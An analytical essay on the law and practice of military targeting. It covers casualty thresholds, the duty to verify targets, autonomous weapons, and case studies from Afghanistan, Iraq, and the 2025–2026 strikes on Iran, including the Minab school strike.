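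Even if the argument succeeds, one of the cases Lieblich cites suggests that it doesn't rule out advance guidance such as a casualty limit, which also binds later decisions. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a company applied for investment grants after spending millions of pounds on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The ministry refused because its policy excluded items costing less than £25, and the House of Lords upheld the refusal. It held that a ministry with a great many applications may adopt a policy precise enough to be called a rule, provided that officials remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By that test, a commander may set numbers and categories in advance, so long as someone can still hear a reason to depart from them.

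In a fast strike, the people under attack cannot present their case, so a crew member or analyst has to notice any new fact and raise it. Guidance can help by telling staff to refer unusual cases to their superiors, but staff need judgement to see that a case is unusual. Similarly, some defenders of autonomous weapons suggest programming them to freeze when a situation becomes too complex, but Lieblich replies that recognising complexity already takes discretion.

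Lieblich also argues that it is not enough for programmers to have exercised this discretion in advance, because the duty is to exercise it at the time of the attack. He applies this argument, more tentatively, to places where only enemy fighters are present. Someone must still notice whether a fighter has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, because the law then forbids attacking him.

### Rules as a restraint on fear and anger

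Soldiers have always worked under codified rules. They learn the law of armed conflict as a set of prohibitions and carry cards that summarise the rules of engagement, and their commanders punish breaches. Nobody thinks this makes them incapable of moral judgement. Much of the case for rules is that people judge badly when they are frightened, exhausted or grieving for friends. Lieblich acknowledges that defenders of autonomous weapons can point to fear, prejudice and sadism on real battlefields. A captain who wants revenge for yesterday's ambush may persuade himself that a house is a command post. He has less room to do so if he needs a second source, or approval from an officer who was not at the ambush.

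The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh thinks robots could enforce the law without the biases people bring to it, and would perfect the rule of law. That depends on the content of the law, because even calm, consistent people can do a great deal of harm if their instructions are bad. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, object to treating systematic killing as desirable in war, and point out that it was part of some of the darkest episodes in history.

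Rules restrain anger only when the people who write them are calmer than the people who apply them. That is a fair assumption when staff draft criteria in peacetime and review them with lawyers, but a much less safe one when commanders issue an order on the day their country is attacked.

### The freedom not to fire

All these arguments concern whether an attacker gets the answer right. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), critics' core objection to autonomous weapons is also that they cannot reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose such weapons even if they could follow the law as well as people do, or better.

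Their reason is that the law of armed conflict permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them. Their main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, by way of the philosopher Michael Walzer. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. The law allowed Orwell to fire, and a machine calibrated to the limits of the law would have done so. Orwell held his fire because he no longer saw a "Fascist", only a fellow creature.

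The two lawyers base their case on the soldier's ability to choose otherwise, for any reason or none. They do not base it on compassion, because soldiers also bring cruelty and rage to the battlefield. Because the soldier can choose, the outcome is not fixed in advance and the person under attack can hope. The lawyers fear that without this choice, armies would use all the force the law allows against every lawful target.

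They add that a weapon that reduced harm dramatically might still be justified, though the case for it would have to be stronger than a count of lives. They also note that if engineers built machines that held back as people sometimes do, the part of the argument that relies on the law being permissive would weaken.

A soldier who only applies guidance is a difficult test for this view. For example, a duty officer might check each target against a table and, in three years, never refuse a strike that the table allowed. Shany and Shereshevsky would probably still distinguish him from a machine, because their criterion is the "formal ability to choose", not freedom from pressure. They also distinguish soldiers who defer to a computer's recommendations from machines, because those soldiers could override the recommendations.

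This standard is very easy to meet. The officer may order exactly the strikes that a machine with the same table would have made, and differ from it only in that he could have refused but never did. The people in the places he targets may hope for mercy, but they would be wrong to expect it.

The law of armed conflict does not oblige an officer to attack, but his own army's orders can. NATO's sample table, for example, includes an instruction to strike certain launchers at once, and an officer who disregards a lawful order of that kind may face a court martial. Guidance can therefore require a subordinate to do what international law only permits. Unlike Orwell, who needed nobody's permission to lower his rifle, a pilot who holds fire may have to justify it on the radio within seconds.

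Guidance can also protect restraint. A commander can write "may attack" instead of "will attack", tell crews that they will not have to explain a decision to hold fire, and set criteria narrower than the law's. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that force will expand to its legal limit, but whether it does therefore depends partly on how commanders write their instructions. Obedient officers following a permissive table could produce nearly the same result.

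### A number of acceptable deaths

Casualty thresholds are the hardest to classify as either rules or standards. A threshold covers only the expected harm and leaves out the military advantage of the particular attack. Whoever sets it has to assume some typical advantage, and the number replaces the comparison of harm and advantage that the officer on duty would otherwise have to make.

With an invented limit of five expected deaths, the substitution can go wrong in both directions:

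| Attack | Expected civilian deaths | Within the limit? | Excessive harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher about to fire at a crowded city | 8 | No | Probably not |
| Launcher in a repair yard, out of use for a month | 4 | Yes | Hard to say |
| Lone lookout with a radio | 4 | Yes | Probably |

If the threshold only determines who can approve an attack, these errors do limited damage. A more senior commander can approve the first attack, though this takes some time. The officer on duty should refuse the third, because authority to approve four deaths does not make them proportionate. The damage is greater if officers treat the limit as an allowance. They have some incentive to do so, because an estimate of six means a call to headquarters and an explanation, while an estimate of four may require neither. An officer in a hurry will try to get the estimate below the limit, and may put less effort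 into asking whether the target is worth four lives.

US forces used a threshold called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq it was 30, and a planned air strike likely to kill more civilians than that needed the approval of Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense. Michael Gordon reported in the New York Times in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all were approved. Commanders may have put forward only strong cases, or the referral may have been a formality. In April 2016 USA Today reported a value of up to ten civilian casualties for some areas in the air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The law of proportionality had not changed between the two wars, but policy had, and the values differed for that reason and perhaps also because commanders expected different advantages from their strikes.

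A single number can set the acceptable risk to civilians for many strikes, as the Israeli orders of October 2023 show. According to a New York Times investigation published in December 2024, the military leadership issued an order on 7 October, within hours of the Hamas attack on Israel, that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The order also allowed attacks on the lowest-ranking fighters, who had not been a priority in earlier wars in Gaza. In those wars, officers had approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian harm. They could sometimes risk up to five civilian deaths, and rarely ten or more.

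The newspaper also reported an order of 8 October under which strikes could together endanger up to 500 civilians a day. Twenty-five strikes that each endangered 20 civilians would have reached that limit. The leadership removed the daily limit two days later. A few times, senior commanders approved attacks on Hamas leaders knowing that each attack would endanger more than 100 civilians. From November the military tightened some of its rules, and halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger in attacks on low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat.

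In its response, the Israeli military acknowledged its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. It called the conflict unprecedented and hardly comparable to others, citing the scale of the Hamas attack, the fighters hiding among civilians and the tunnels under Gaza. A senior officer told the newspaper anonymously that the leadership had believed Israel faced an existential threat. In an earlier statement, which the Guardian published in April 2024, the military said its procedures required it to assess the expected advantage and civilian harm for each target individually.

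The order and that procedure are compatible in principle, since an officer with authority to risk 20 deaths could still have refused to risk two for a fighter of no importance. But the order raised the permitted harm while extending the list of targets to people whose deaths would bring less military advantage, and proportionality requires the acceptable harm to fall as the advantage falls. A single limit for a senior commander and a new recruit cannot reflect that difference, so the officers approving the strikes had to account for it themselves. The law also compares the harm from an attack with the advantage of that attack. The belief that the country's existence was at stake may explain why the leadership valued victory so highly, but it does not show that killing a low-ranking fighter at home was worth the lives of his neighbours.

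Proportionality and per-strike limits both apply to each attack separately, so neither caps the total if the number of strikes rises. The short-lived daily limit did cap it, but the legal scholar Michael Schmitt told the New York Times that officers might read such a limit as a quota to fill.

### What remains for the people on duty

Residual judgement is what the people carrying out a fast strike must still decide after they have applied all the guidance. It consists of four decisions:

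- They decide whether this object or person belongs to the type that the guidance describes, and whether the evidence is reliable enough to say so.
- They decide whether the harm they expect here would be excessive for what this attack would achieve, even when the estimate is within their limit.
- They decide whether the situation differs from what the authors of the guidance had in mind, in a way that should stop the attack or send the question to someone else.
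- They decide whether to use a permission to attack at all, so far as their orders leave them that choice.

Commanders can make the first decision much easier by setting precise criteria, and they can support the second with estimates and limits. They cannot settle the third by writing more rules, because although a commander may write a rule for when to set another rule aside, someone on duty still has to recognise the case it was meant for.

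## How long a judgement made in advance stays valid

Even well-written guidance can fail because the facts behind it change. A commander's judgement that missile launchers are worth attacking will probably hold for a whole war. An analyst's record that a building is a barracks holds only until the soldiers leave, and an estimate that no civilians are near a launcher may be wrong within a minute. The law of armed conflict sets no time limit on these judgements, but it requires attackers to check a target before they fire and to stop if they discover a mistake. This limits how much of the work a force can do in advance.

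### The duty to check and the duty to stop

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies to anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one. These people must take every feasible step to confirm that the target is a military objective and that no other rule of the treaty forbids attacking it. Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Sari notes that the duty to verify is also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty.

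The duty to stop is weak without the duty to check, because nobody has to call off an attack until a fact has "become apparent", and a staff that never looks may never learn it. The drafters expected information to go out of date. In a 1973 commentary on the draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explained that it had given separate duties to the people who launch an attack because the planners' observations might have been partly wrong and circumstances might have changed since.

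Governments disagreed about who has to do the checking. At the conference that negotiated the treaty, Switzerland and Austria said only senior commanders could realistically do it. According to Sari, most states now take a wider view. The British manual extends the responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, provided he has some discretion over how to carry out the attack. Under that test, a duty officer working from an approval matrix shares the responsibility, and so does a pilot who is allowed to hold fire.

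"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. An earlier draft of the rule required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified the target correctly, but Britain objected that this was unrealistic and the conference settled on feasibility. An attacker who makes a proper effort but still misidentifies the target has therefore not necessarily broken the rule. States differ on how sure an attacker must be. Norway's test is whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain call for reasonable certainty. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the risk that a misidentification would create.

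The checking has to continue until the attack. British staff must constantly review their target lists, and their manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation moves elsewhere. The Danish and Norwegian manuals add that putting a target on an approved list does not end the duty to keep reassessing it against current intelligence.

### What staff can finish before the target appears

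Sari's four elements of verification help to show which parts of this work staff can do early. The table applies them to a human crew hunting for missile launchers:

| Element | What staff can do beforehand | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Study the launcher and decide which sensors should watch which roads | Observing this vehicle and its surroundings |
| Assessing reliability | Decide how many sources must agree and how old a report may be | Judging whether today's reports are good enough |
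| Legal characterisation | Decide that launchers of this type are military objectives | Checking that this vehicle is one of them, and that nothing else protects it |
| Picking out the individual target | Write down how a crew should confirm a match | Confirming that the vehicle in the sights is the one the staff assessed |

Legal characterisation is the easiest judgement to make in advance, but only for some kinds of target. Under the law, an object is a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A missile launcher qualifies by its nature, so a lawyer can classify every launcher of that model before the war. A farmhouse qualifies only if the enemy is using it or intends to, and that judgement stops being valid when the enemy leaves.

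In deliberate targeting, separate teams handle these elements over days or weeks, and one team checks whether the information is accurate and current. But the staff who validate a target work from its folder, which Sari calls an intelligence construct and which may no longer match the actual building or person. He considers verification complete only at positive identification, just before the attack, when someone connects the construct to the real object.

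In dynamic targeting, a single cell often does all of this in quick succession. Continuous tracking keeps the identification valid, because a crew that has watched a truck without interruption knows it is still the same truck. The approving officer then combines the legal check and the command decision, which are separate steps for a planned target.

### A dispute about the moment of activation

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it, so the last human decision comes before there is a particular target to judge. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that can circle over an assigned area for about two and a half hours and dives on any radar whose signals match those of known hostile air defences. The people who launch it can decide in advance that hostile air defence radars are military objectives, but they cannot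 identify the individual radar because nobody has found it yet. Sari concludes that they cannot complete verification when they activate the weapon.

The ICRC takes the opposite position in a 2026 paper on such weapons. It holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. Since nobody intervenes after activation, they must make the judgement by then. The ICRC treats activation as the start of the attack and expects the user to assess every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. Each target must be a military objective when the weapon strikes it, and the user has to allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC therefore wants limits on the types of target, the area and the duration.

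In 2021, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) asked but did not settle how far ahead of an attack people may make the assessments the law requires, how long an assessment stays valid after activation, and whether anyone has to keep it up to date. They also recorded different views on whether an attack by such a weapon begins when it is activated, when it identifies a possible target, or when it selects one to strike. A Harpy can select a target more than two hours after it is activated.

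Sari thinks the ICRC's position implies that all autonomous weapons are unlawful, although the ICRC wants to ban only some of them. If people must make every legal assessment before activation, and one of those assessments is impossible at that point, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept that result. Sari avoids it by rejecting the premise that only people may make the assessments, since Article 57 does not say what instruments planners may use. But he thinks the duty to do everything feasible requires people to take part, other things being equal, where they can feasibly make the assessments and would do so more reliably than the machine. They need not take part if their involvement would slow the attack so much that its military advantage disappeared.

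The ICRC's demand is more feasible than Sari suggests when the area is small and the time short. Suppose an operator knows that only three radars of a certain type are within the weapon's reach, that all three belong to air defence batteries, and that nothing else can take their place in the next ten minutes. She has then in effect already checked whichever radar the weapon finds. If the weapon searched a whole province over an afternoon, the same claim would be a forecast, which is not verification. This suggests, in answer to SIPRI's question about duration, that an assessment stays valid as long as nothing it depends on could have changed without someone noticing.

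### A crew and a target nobody foresaw

Advance guidance for a human crew has the same gap as the Harpy's instructions. The ICRC says that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, and that forces must keep collecting and analysing information until the launch. A crew is at least present to do this after the instructions are issued.

For the launcher in the invented 18-minute case, that means confirming a match and looking at the surroundings. For the unidentified truck with six tubes, people who have never seen such a truck must carry out all four elements of verification.

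Less time makes fewer checks feasible, but it matters whether the enemy or the attacker set the deadline. If a launcher crew will drive away in 18 minutes, everyone hunting it has to work within that limit. A headquarters that wants to hit 50 buildings by midnight has set its own deadline, and could check each building more carefully if it attacked fewer or waited until morning. The law allows for military considerations, so a fast pace may be justified, but the commander who chose it should still have to explain why the strikes could not happen later.

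Staff also need to know which inherited judgements may be out of date. Army target selection standards already set a maximum age for sightings, because vehicles move. A judgement about a building can also become outdated, even though the building stays in place, because the people inside can change without any sign visible from above.

### Fordow and Natanz, June 2025

Two American operations against Iran, about eight months apart, show the difference between a fresh judgement and an old one. *The Hour That Worked* (RUSI, 2026), by guest contributor Burak Oktenli, presents them as opposite models of command.

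The first was Operation Midnight Hammer. On the night of 21 June 2025, seven B-2 bombers flew from Missouri towards Iran while a second group flew over the Pacific as a decoy. In about 25 minutes, the force dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan.

Before the strike on Fordow, engineers had developed the bomb for deeply buried targets and tested it repeatedly. Planners had worked out how many bombs the mountain at Fordow and the shallower bunkers at Natanz would each need, and had reserved the Tomahawks for Isfahan. According to Oktenli, they confirmed every pairing of weapon and target beforehand. The lead pilot over Fordow did not decide whether to attack it, which weapon to use or how many to drop. Oktenli distinguishes this from delegated engagement authority, because the bomber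 crews were carrying out a script.

Most of the facts behind that script change slowly. The depth of a bunker under a mountain does not change from year to year, and Oktenli accepts that American intelligence had watched these sites for years. Conditions were therefore close to ideal for the early judgements to stay valid. Experts made them without hurry about a few places, and other people kept watching those places afterwards.

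### Minab, February 2026

Operation Epic Fury began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. US Central Command hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that work that used to take hours or days took seconds with AI tools.

That morning, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Other counts are as high as 175.

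The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and its building had once been inside the base. Amnesty International studied satellite images and found that the wall separating them was built between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. The school had its own website and was active on social media, but a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as part of the base. According to Futurism, The New York Times reported in March that officers at Central Command had used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. An American official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation also appeared to point to a US strike.

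Oktenli estimates that the data was roughly nine years old, which would make it slightly newer than the wall. Both dates are approximate, but if they are right, the record was already wrong when someone last updated it.

The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October 2026. According to Crust News, a site hostile to the Trump administration, Bloomberg reported that the findings had been nearly complete for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold them until at least after the congressional elections on 3 November. The unpublished report is said to blame flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It called the school "clearly identifiable" and said that the failure to update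 the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

Public knowledge of AI's role is incomplete. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets in the campaign and help choose weapons for them. Maven is a Palantir program that combines intelligence from many sources and lets staff plan strikes on one screen. Sources told the New York Times that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, worked with Maven to pick out points of interest for intelligence officers. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, but no published finding answers that question.

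People close to the events have blamed different causes over time. The title of Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reflects what sources told the outlet in March. By September, Bloomberg was citing officials involved in the internal review who blamed overreliance on AI, along with staffing cuts, poor intelligence and old images. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays Bloomberg's report, but the headline goes further than the officials did. The two accounts are compatible, since some staff could have left a wrong record in the database and others could then have trusted a program that presented it quickly and neatly.

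The military missed a note that identified the site as a school, according to The Decoder, whose article draws on a Los Angeles Times report about technical failures behind the strike. If so, someone in the system may have known what the site was, but the information did not reach anyone who could stop the strike. Whether the duty to cancel applied depends largely on whether the note made it "apparent" to the people in charge that the site was a school, or was only available to them.

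### Was Minab a hurried judgement or an old one?

Oktenli wants people to keep making decisions about force, but to make them early, with full information and no time pressure, because machines now work faster than people can deliberate. He argues that at Minab the targeting cycle had been compressed to seconds, which removed the time in which someone would have checked the data. He proposes an inspectable point before action at which people have authorised the use of force and confirmed that the underlying information is current.

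Oktenli anticipates the objection that Midnight Hammer was an easier problem, since it involved a few fixed sites under long observation, while Epic Fury had a much longer list of targets. He accepts that the scale and type of target explain part of the difference, but argues that they do not explain why the Minab strike went wrong. Though the school was not hard to find, he says no step in the process required anyone to ask whether nine-year-old data was still accurate.

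The reply is reasonable but limited, and he cites no source for the claim about the missing step. US and NATO doctrine both provide for checks on a target before an attack. Central Command's staff may have skipped them or carried them out using the same old record. Semafor pointed out that human reviewers who saw only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. They needed to compare an old satellite image with a recent one, which would have shown the new walls and a separate entrance. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

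The difference in scale also weakens the contrast between the operations more than Oktenli acknowledges. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 200 records in the American files was badly wrong. An attack on three sites would avoid all such errors about 98.5% of the time, however its planners had organised command, while a day with 1,000 targets would include five on average. At that rate, luck alone would probably have produced the clean result in June 2025. The success at Fordow therefore adds little to the case for an inspectable point, which has to rest on what went wrong at Minab.

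The error at Minab looks like a judgement made too early. Years before the war, somebody had recorded, presumably without time pressure, that the building belonged to a military base. That may have been correct at the time. The record stayed in a database until officers used it to produce coordinates. A rule that people should settle targets well before action would not have saved the school, because in a sense people had settled this target years earlier.

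Speed on the day is also an incomplete explanation because Washington and its ally chose when the war began, so staff could have rechecked fixed targets in the weeks before. If comparing two images takes 20 minutes, 40 analysts could have gone through 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. The 20 minutes is a guess, and the comparison would not catch every error, but at that order of magnitude the check seems feasible. Staff had time unless they added the school at the last moment, which nobody has reported. The staffing cuts that officials mentioned to Bloomberg may explain more than the pace of the first morning does.

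Oktenli also answers the objection that no military can script every operation in advance. He agrees, and claims only that there should be a point that others, particularly allies, can inspect, whatever the tempo. NATO members can hold up a "red card", refusing to take part in a strike that breaches their own rules, but they need time to see the target and the intelligence behind it. He wants NATO's standards for military AI to require that people establish both the authority and the validity of the data before deployment.

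That requirement combines two judgements that go out of date at different rates. A government can decide months ahead who may order an attack on a missile base, which gives an ally time to read the decision. Confirmation that the site is still a missile base is more useful the closer it comes to the attack. For a fixed target, a sensible inspectable point would show the date of the latest image, who compared it with the older record and what they found. Software could do some of this. The Decoder reported that targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing the target database with public services such as Google Maps, so that a person checks again when, for example, the map shows a school where the database lists a barracks.

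For a target nobody had foreseen, there can be no such point before deployment. The closest equivalent is the approval decision, provided the officer can see how old each fact is and has the few minutes needed to question one. Information about the target is fresh because a crew is watching it live, but information about its surroundings may be out of date. If a launcher had stopped beside the wall in Minab, a duty officer would have looked for protected sites nearby, and a list compiled from the same outdated record would have shown only a military base.

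## What happened when authority was held back, delegated or stretched

A duty officer who finds a launcher beside a school needs current facts and either permission to fire or someone he can quickly ask for it. Since 2001, US commanders have tried keeping the authority to approve strikes in Florida, delegating it to a shift chief before a war began, and tightening the rules midway through a campaign. At least one small unit bypassed the rules entirely. The effect of the guidance is hard to isolate because the enemy and the terrain changed along with it. But these campaigns give some idea of how people on duty use written guidance, which the manuals cannot show.

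### Afghanistan, 2001: permission from Florida

The American air war against the Taliban and al-Qaeda consisted largely of fast strikes. About 80% of the time, crews received their targets only after take-off (Grant, *An Air War Like No Other*, 2002). A five-person cell at the air headquarters in Saudi Arabia handled these targets without written procedures. *Command in Air War* (Kometer, 2007) describes the cell's members walking around their building and to another one to collect signatures on a spreadsheet. They then usually had to wait for US Central Command in Tampa, eight time zones away, where the officer they needed might be asleep.

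The guidance on who could approve which strikes was more precise. The defence analyst Benjamin Lambeth sets it out in *Air Power Against Terror* (2005), a study for RAND, an American research institute. Under rules issued the day before the bombing began, only Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, could approve strikes on "sensitive" targets. These targets included roads, power supplies and any target linked to Taliban leaders where an attack might have political effects. Mosques were off limits even with enemy soldiers inside.

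Within two days this proved unworkable, and Rumsfeld passed most of the authority to General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command. In November Franks passed it to his director of operations, who was also in Tampa. The air commander in Saudi Arabia never received it and could not approve any strike that risked harming civilians.

The arrangement failed on the first night. A Predator drone followed a column of vehicles that some officers thought was carrying the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. The column stopped in Kandahar outside a building that one expert took for a mosque and another for a private house. According to Lambeth, Franks was inclined to attack until his lawyer warned that the column might be a trap and that civilians might die. The request to strike went to Rumsfeld, who approved it immediately and called the president. By then the man thought to be Omar had gone, and the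 drone fired at the people who remained.

Others remember that night differently. Kometer writes that Franks insists his lawyer agreed to every target. The air commanders had fighters 20 miles away and were telephoning Tampa for permission to use them when a vehicle in the column blew up, which surprised them. The drone that hit it belonged to the CIA and took its orders from Central Command. Franks had apparently wanted the fighters to attack earlier, while the column was in open desert, but the air commanders never got the message. Kometer concludes that keeping a decision at a high level can weaken central control, because Tampa had the authority but did not directly control the aircraft.

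Some of the lawyer's reported doubts were unrelated to the building in Kandahar. One was that Omar might count as a foreign leader, whom the United States must not assassinate, and another was that Central Command's legal staff had not yet cleared the drone's missile for use. As Lambeth points out, staff had three weeks to settle such questions before the bombing began. Only the question of whether the building was a mosque had to wait until that night.

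Air headquarters reportedly had senior Taliban or al-Qaeda leaders in view as many as ten times in the first six weeks, and never got clearance in time. In another case, a drone found a house that a Taliban commander was using as his headquarters. It had once belonged to Abdul Rashid Dostum, an Afghan warlord on the American side, and Central Command's intelligence director wanted Dostum to confirm that it was the right house. The check was sensible, because Dostum had tried several times to get American aircraft to bomb his rivals, but the photographs took three days to reach him, and by then the Taliban had moved out.

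Britain also insisted on approving targets for American bombers flying from its island of Diego Garcia, and more than once it vetoed a fast strike because the aircraft had just refuelled from a British tanker. Officials in London eventually tired of 4 a.m. calls and gave their senior officer in Tampa more of this authority.

### A rule that nobody had written

The rules did not require some of the waiting in Afghanistan. Kindley (2004), in *Why Won't You Drop, Damn You!?*, describes a case from November 2001, when he was serving in a US Navy fighter squadron. An American controller on the ground near Mazar-i-Sharif was under fire from a building. He read its coordinates to two F/A-18s overhead and cleared them to bomb it, but the pilots held off. They had sent the coordinates through a radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia and then Tampa, and were waiting for confirmation and a damage estimate,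 which typically took up to two hours.

The published rules of engagement would have let the pilots drop their bombs immediately. Kindley writes that crews on two aircraft carriers misunderstood the rules in the same way, as did the controllers in the radar aircraft and the watch officers in Saudi Arabia. Every pilot had passed a test on the rules, but the test dealt mainly with combat between aircraft, and most squadrons took it as a group, discussing the answers as they went.

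Commanders made the first error worse by wrongly telling crews that a satellite-guided bomb needed coordinates refined by specialists through a technical process called mensuration. Few people outside Tampa and Saudi Arabia could do this. The bomb will fly to any coordinates a pilot enters, though it may miss if they are wrong. The supposed requirement came from a procurement document for the weapon.

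A junior officer told Kindley this story and asked what he should have done. Kindley had also heard the tape. It is one incident, but it fits a pattern Lambeth found at headquarters, where each level tended to read its instructions cautiously and add its own safeguard. Staff then stopped proposing targets they expected officials in Tampa to refuse. Commanders may think a crew is following their guidance when it is following a stricter version that nobody in authority chose.

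Lambeth does not blame the rules themselves. President Bush wanted to avoid the appearance of waging war on Afghans or Islam, and the United States could have lost the use of Pakistan's airspace if many civilians had died. The air staff accepted these reasons but objected that they were not allowed to apply the rules themselves, and that Central Command had borrowed its approval process from patrols over southern Iraq, where less was at stake.

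His evidence favours that view because he wrote the study for the air headquarters and relied heavily on airmen who had lost the argument. They could list the strikes that Tampa had delayed, but nobody could know how many civilians would have died if it had approved them all. Nobody established how many of the ten supposed leaders were actually leaders, either.

### Iraq, 2003: permission in advance

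Seventeen months later, Franks fought a much larger war with most of the approvals arranged beforehand. He moved his headquarters to the region and issued an approval matrix that set, for each class of time-sensitive target, who could approve a strike and how much verification they needed. He gave the air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, authority over many of these targets, including Scud missiles. Moseley delegated authority over the Scuds to the chief of his targeting cell. Controllers in radar aircraft could often direct those attacks themselves, using procedures rehearsed in Nevada.

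Each day Moseley's strategy staff also told the cell which newly found targets justified diverting an aircraft, and which planned targets it could give up in exchange. The cell entered every new target on a display that the different headquarters shared, with a box for each office that had to agree. It concentrated on turning all the boxes green before an attack. Kometer reports that the whole procedure took anything from minutes to hours. Two attempts to kill Saddam Hussein show where the time went:

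| | 19 March 2003 | 7 April 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to approve | President Bush and the National Security Council | No one above Franks |
| Aircraft | Still on the ground | A B-1 bomber already in the air, waiting for a target |
| Effect on other plans | Changed the opening of the war | Little |
| Time from tip to bombs | 6.5 hours | 45 minutes |
| Was Saddam killed? | No | No |

Delegation does not explain all the time saved, because the bomber was also much closer. Both attacks failed. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical report on the first 30 days of the war, lists 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, 50 of them against leaders. Human Rights Watch (2006), citing its earlier investigation *Off Target*, said that there were more than 50 strikes on leaders and that none killed its intended target.

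The attackers relied on intercepted satellite phone calls, and the other intelligence they used to confirm them proved inadequate. They could locate a target only to within a radius of 100 metres, according to 4ni's *Coalition strategy led to hundreds of Iraqi civilian deaths*, a news report on the investigation. That is an area of about three hectares, which can contain dozens of houses in a residential district. The bombs were far more accurate than the information used to aim them. A man told Human Rights Watch (2003) that he had gone into his garden in Basra for water on 5 April when a bomb hit the house next door.

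Franks had settled the priority and the approval in advance, but the people on duty still had to judge whether a phone signal was good enough evidence that a particular man was in a particular house. Faster approval could not improve that evidence. If anything, striking within 45 minutes of a tip left less time to discover that the tip was wrong. A stricter standard for identifying leaders in cities would probably have prevented many of these strikes, and little would have been lost, since none of them killed its target.

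The largest category of time-sensitive target raises a similar doubt. The Air Force counted 102 missions against weapons of mass destruction, but American inspectors later found no stockpiles in Iraq. The category also included surface-to-surface missiles, which Iraq did have; it launched 19, none at Israel, compared with 88 Scuds in the 1991 war. Kometer writes that the cell's members were proud of that record. Iraq may have had fewer missiles to fire, though, so it is unclear how much the cell contributed. The Air Force's report gives no outcomes for the 156 time-sensitive missions, or for another 686 against "dynamic" targets, its name for mobile or otherwise important targets that did not qualify as time-sensitive.

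### Most crews had only a few lines of guidance

The targeting cell handled the strikes that generals cared about most, but these were a small part of the war. Aircraft struck roughly 19,900 aim points, of which about 15,600 were in two other categories, close air support for troops and "killbox interdiction". A killbox was a square about 30 nautical miles on each side in which crews looked for targets themselves. The order sometimes named a specific target, but normally it listed priorities, such as armour first and then artillery. Planners added a sentence or two on the mission's purpose, and crews told Kometer that this was very helpful when something unexpected came up.

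This minimal advance guidance left identification and the estimate of civilian harm largely to the one or two people in the cockpit. Kindley describes an F-14 crew that found tanks moving towards friendly troops. The crew identified the tanks, checked from the air for civilians and friendly forces, and attacked, all within the rules. Kindley then prints a typical infrared picture from a fighter's display and asks whether the reader can make out the tank. He says in a footnote that, as far as he can tell, there isn't one. He had complained that pilots had too little freedom in Afghanistan, and he wondered whether Central Command had now overcorrected.

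Crews did not always report exactly what they had hit, and army commanders often could not tell whether a request for an attack had produced one. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who led the army's main force, preferred to pick targets through his own headquarters. He said his data showed that attacks on those targets weakened the enemy while killbox attacks did not. Kometer doubts the comparison because there was no good way to measure what the killbox attacks had done. The US Marines, fighting the same enemy at the same time, opened killboxes closer to their own troops and let the crews choose targets.

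### Afghanistan again: planned and unplanned strikes

Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008) examines civilian deaths from air strikes during the long fight against insurgents in Afghanistan. It separates planned strikes on chosen targets from unplanned ones, which mostly supported "troops in contact", the military term for soldiers who have run into the enemy and may need help from the air. Civilians rarely died in the planned strikes. AIN's *Report Scores Civilian Deaths, Shortcomings in U.S./NATO Afghan Air Ops* (2008), an aviation news story, gives Human Rights Watch's overall estimate as 556 civilians killed in 47 strikes between January 2006 and July 2008. NATO and Central Command disputed the figures.

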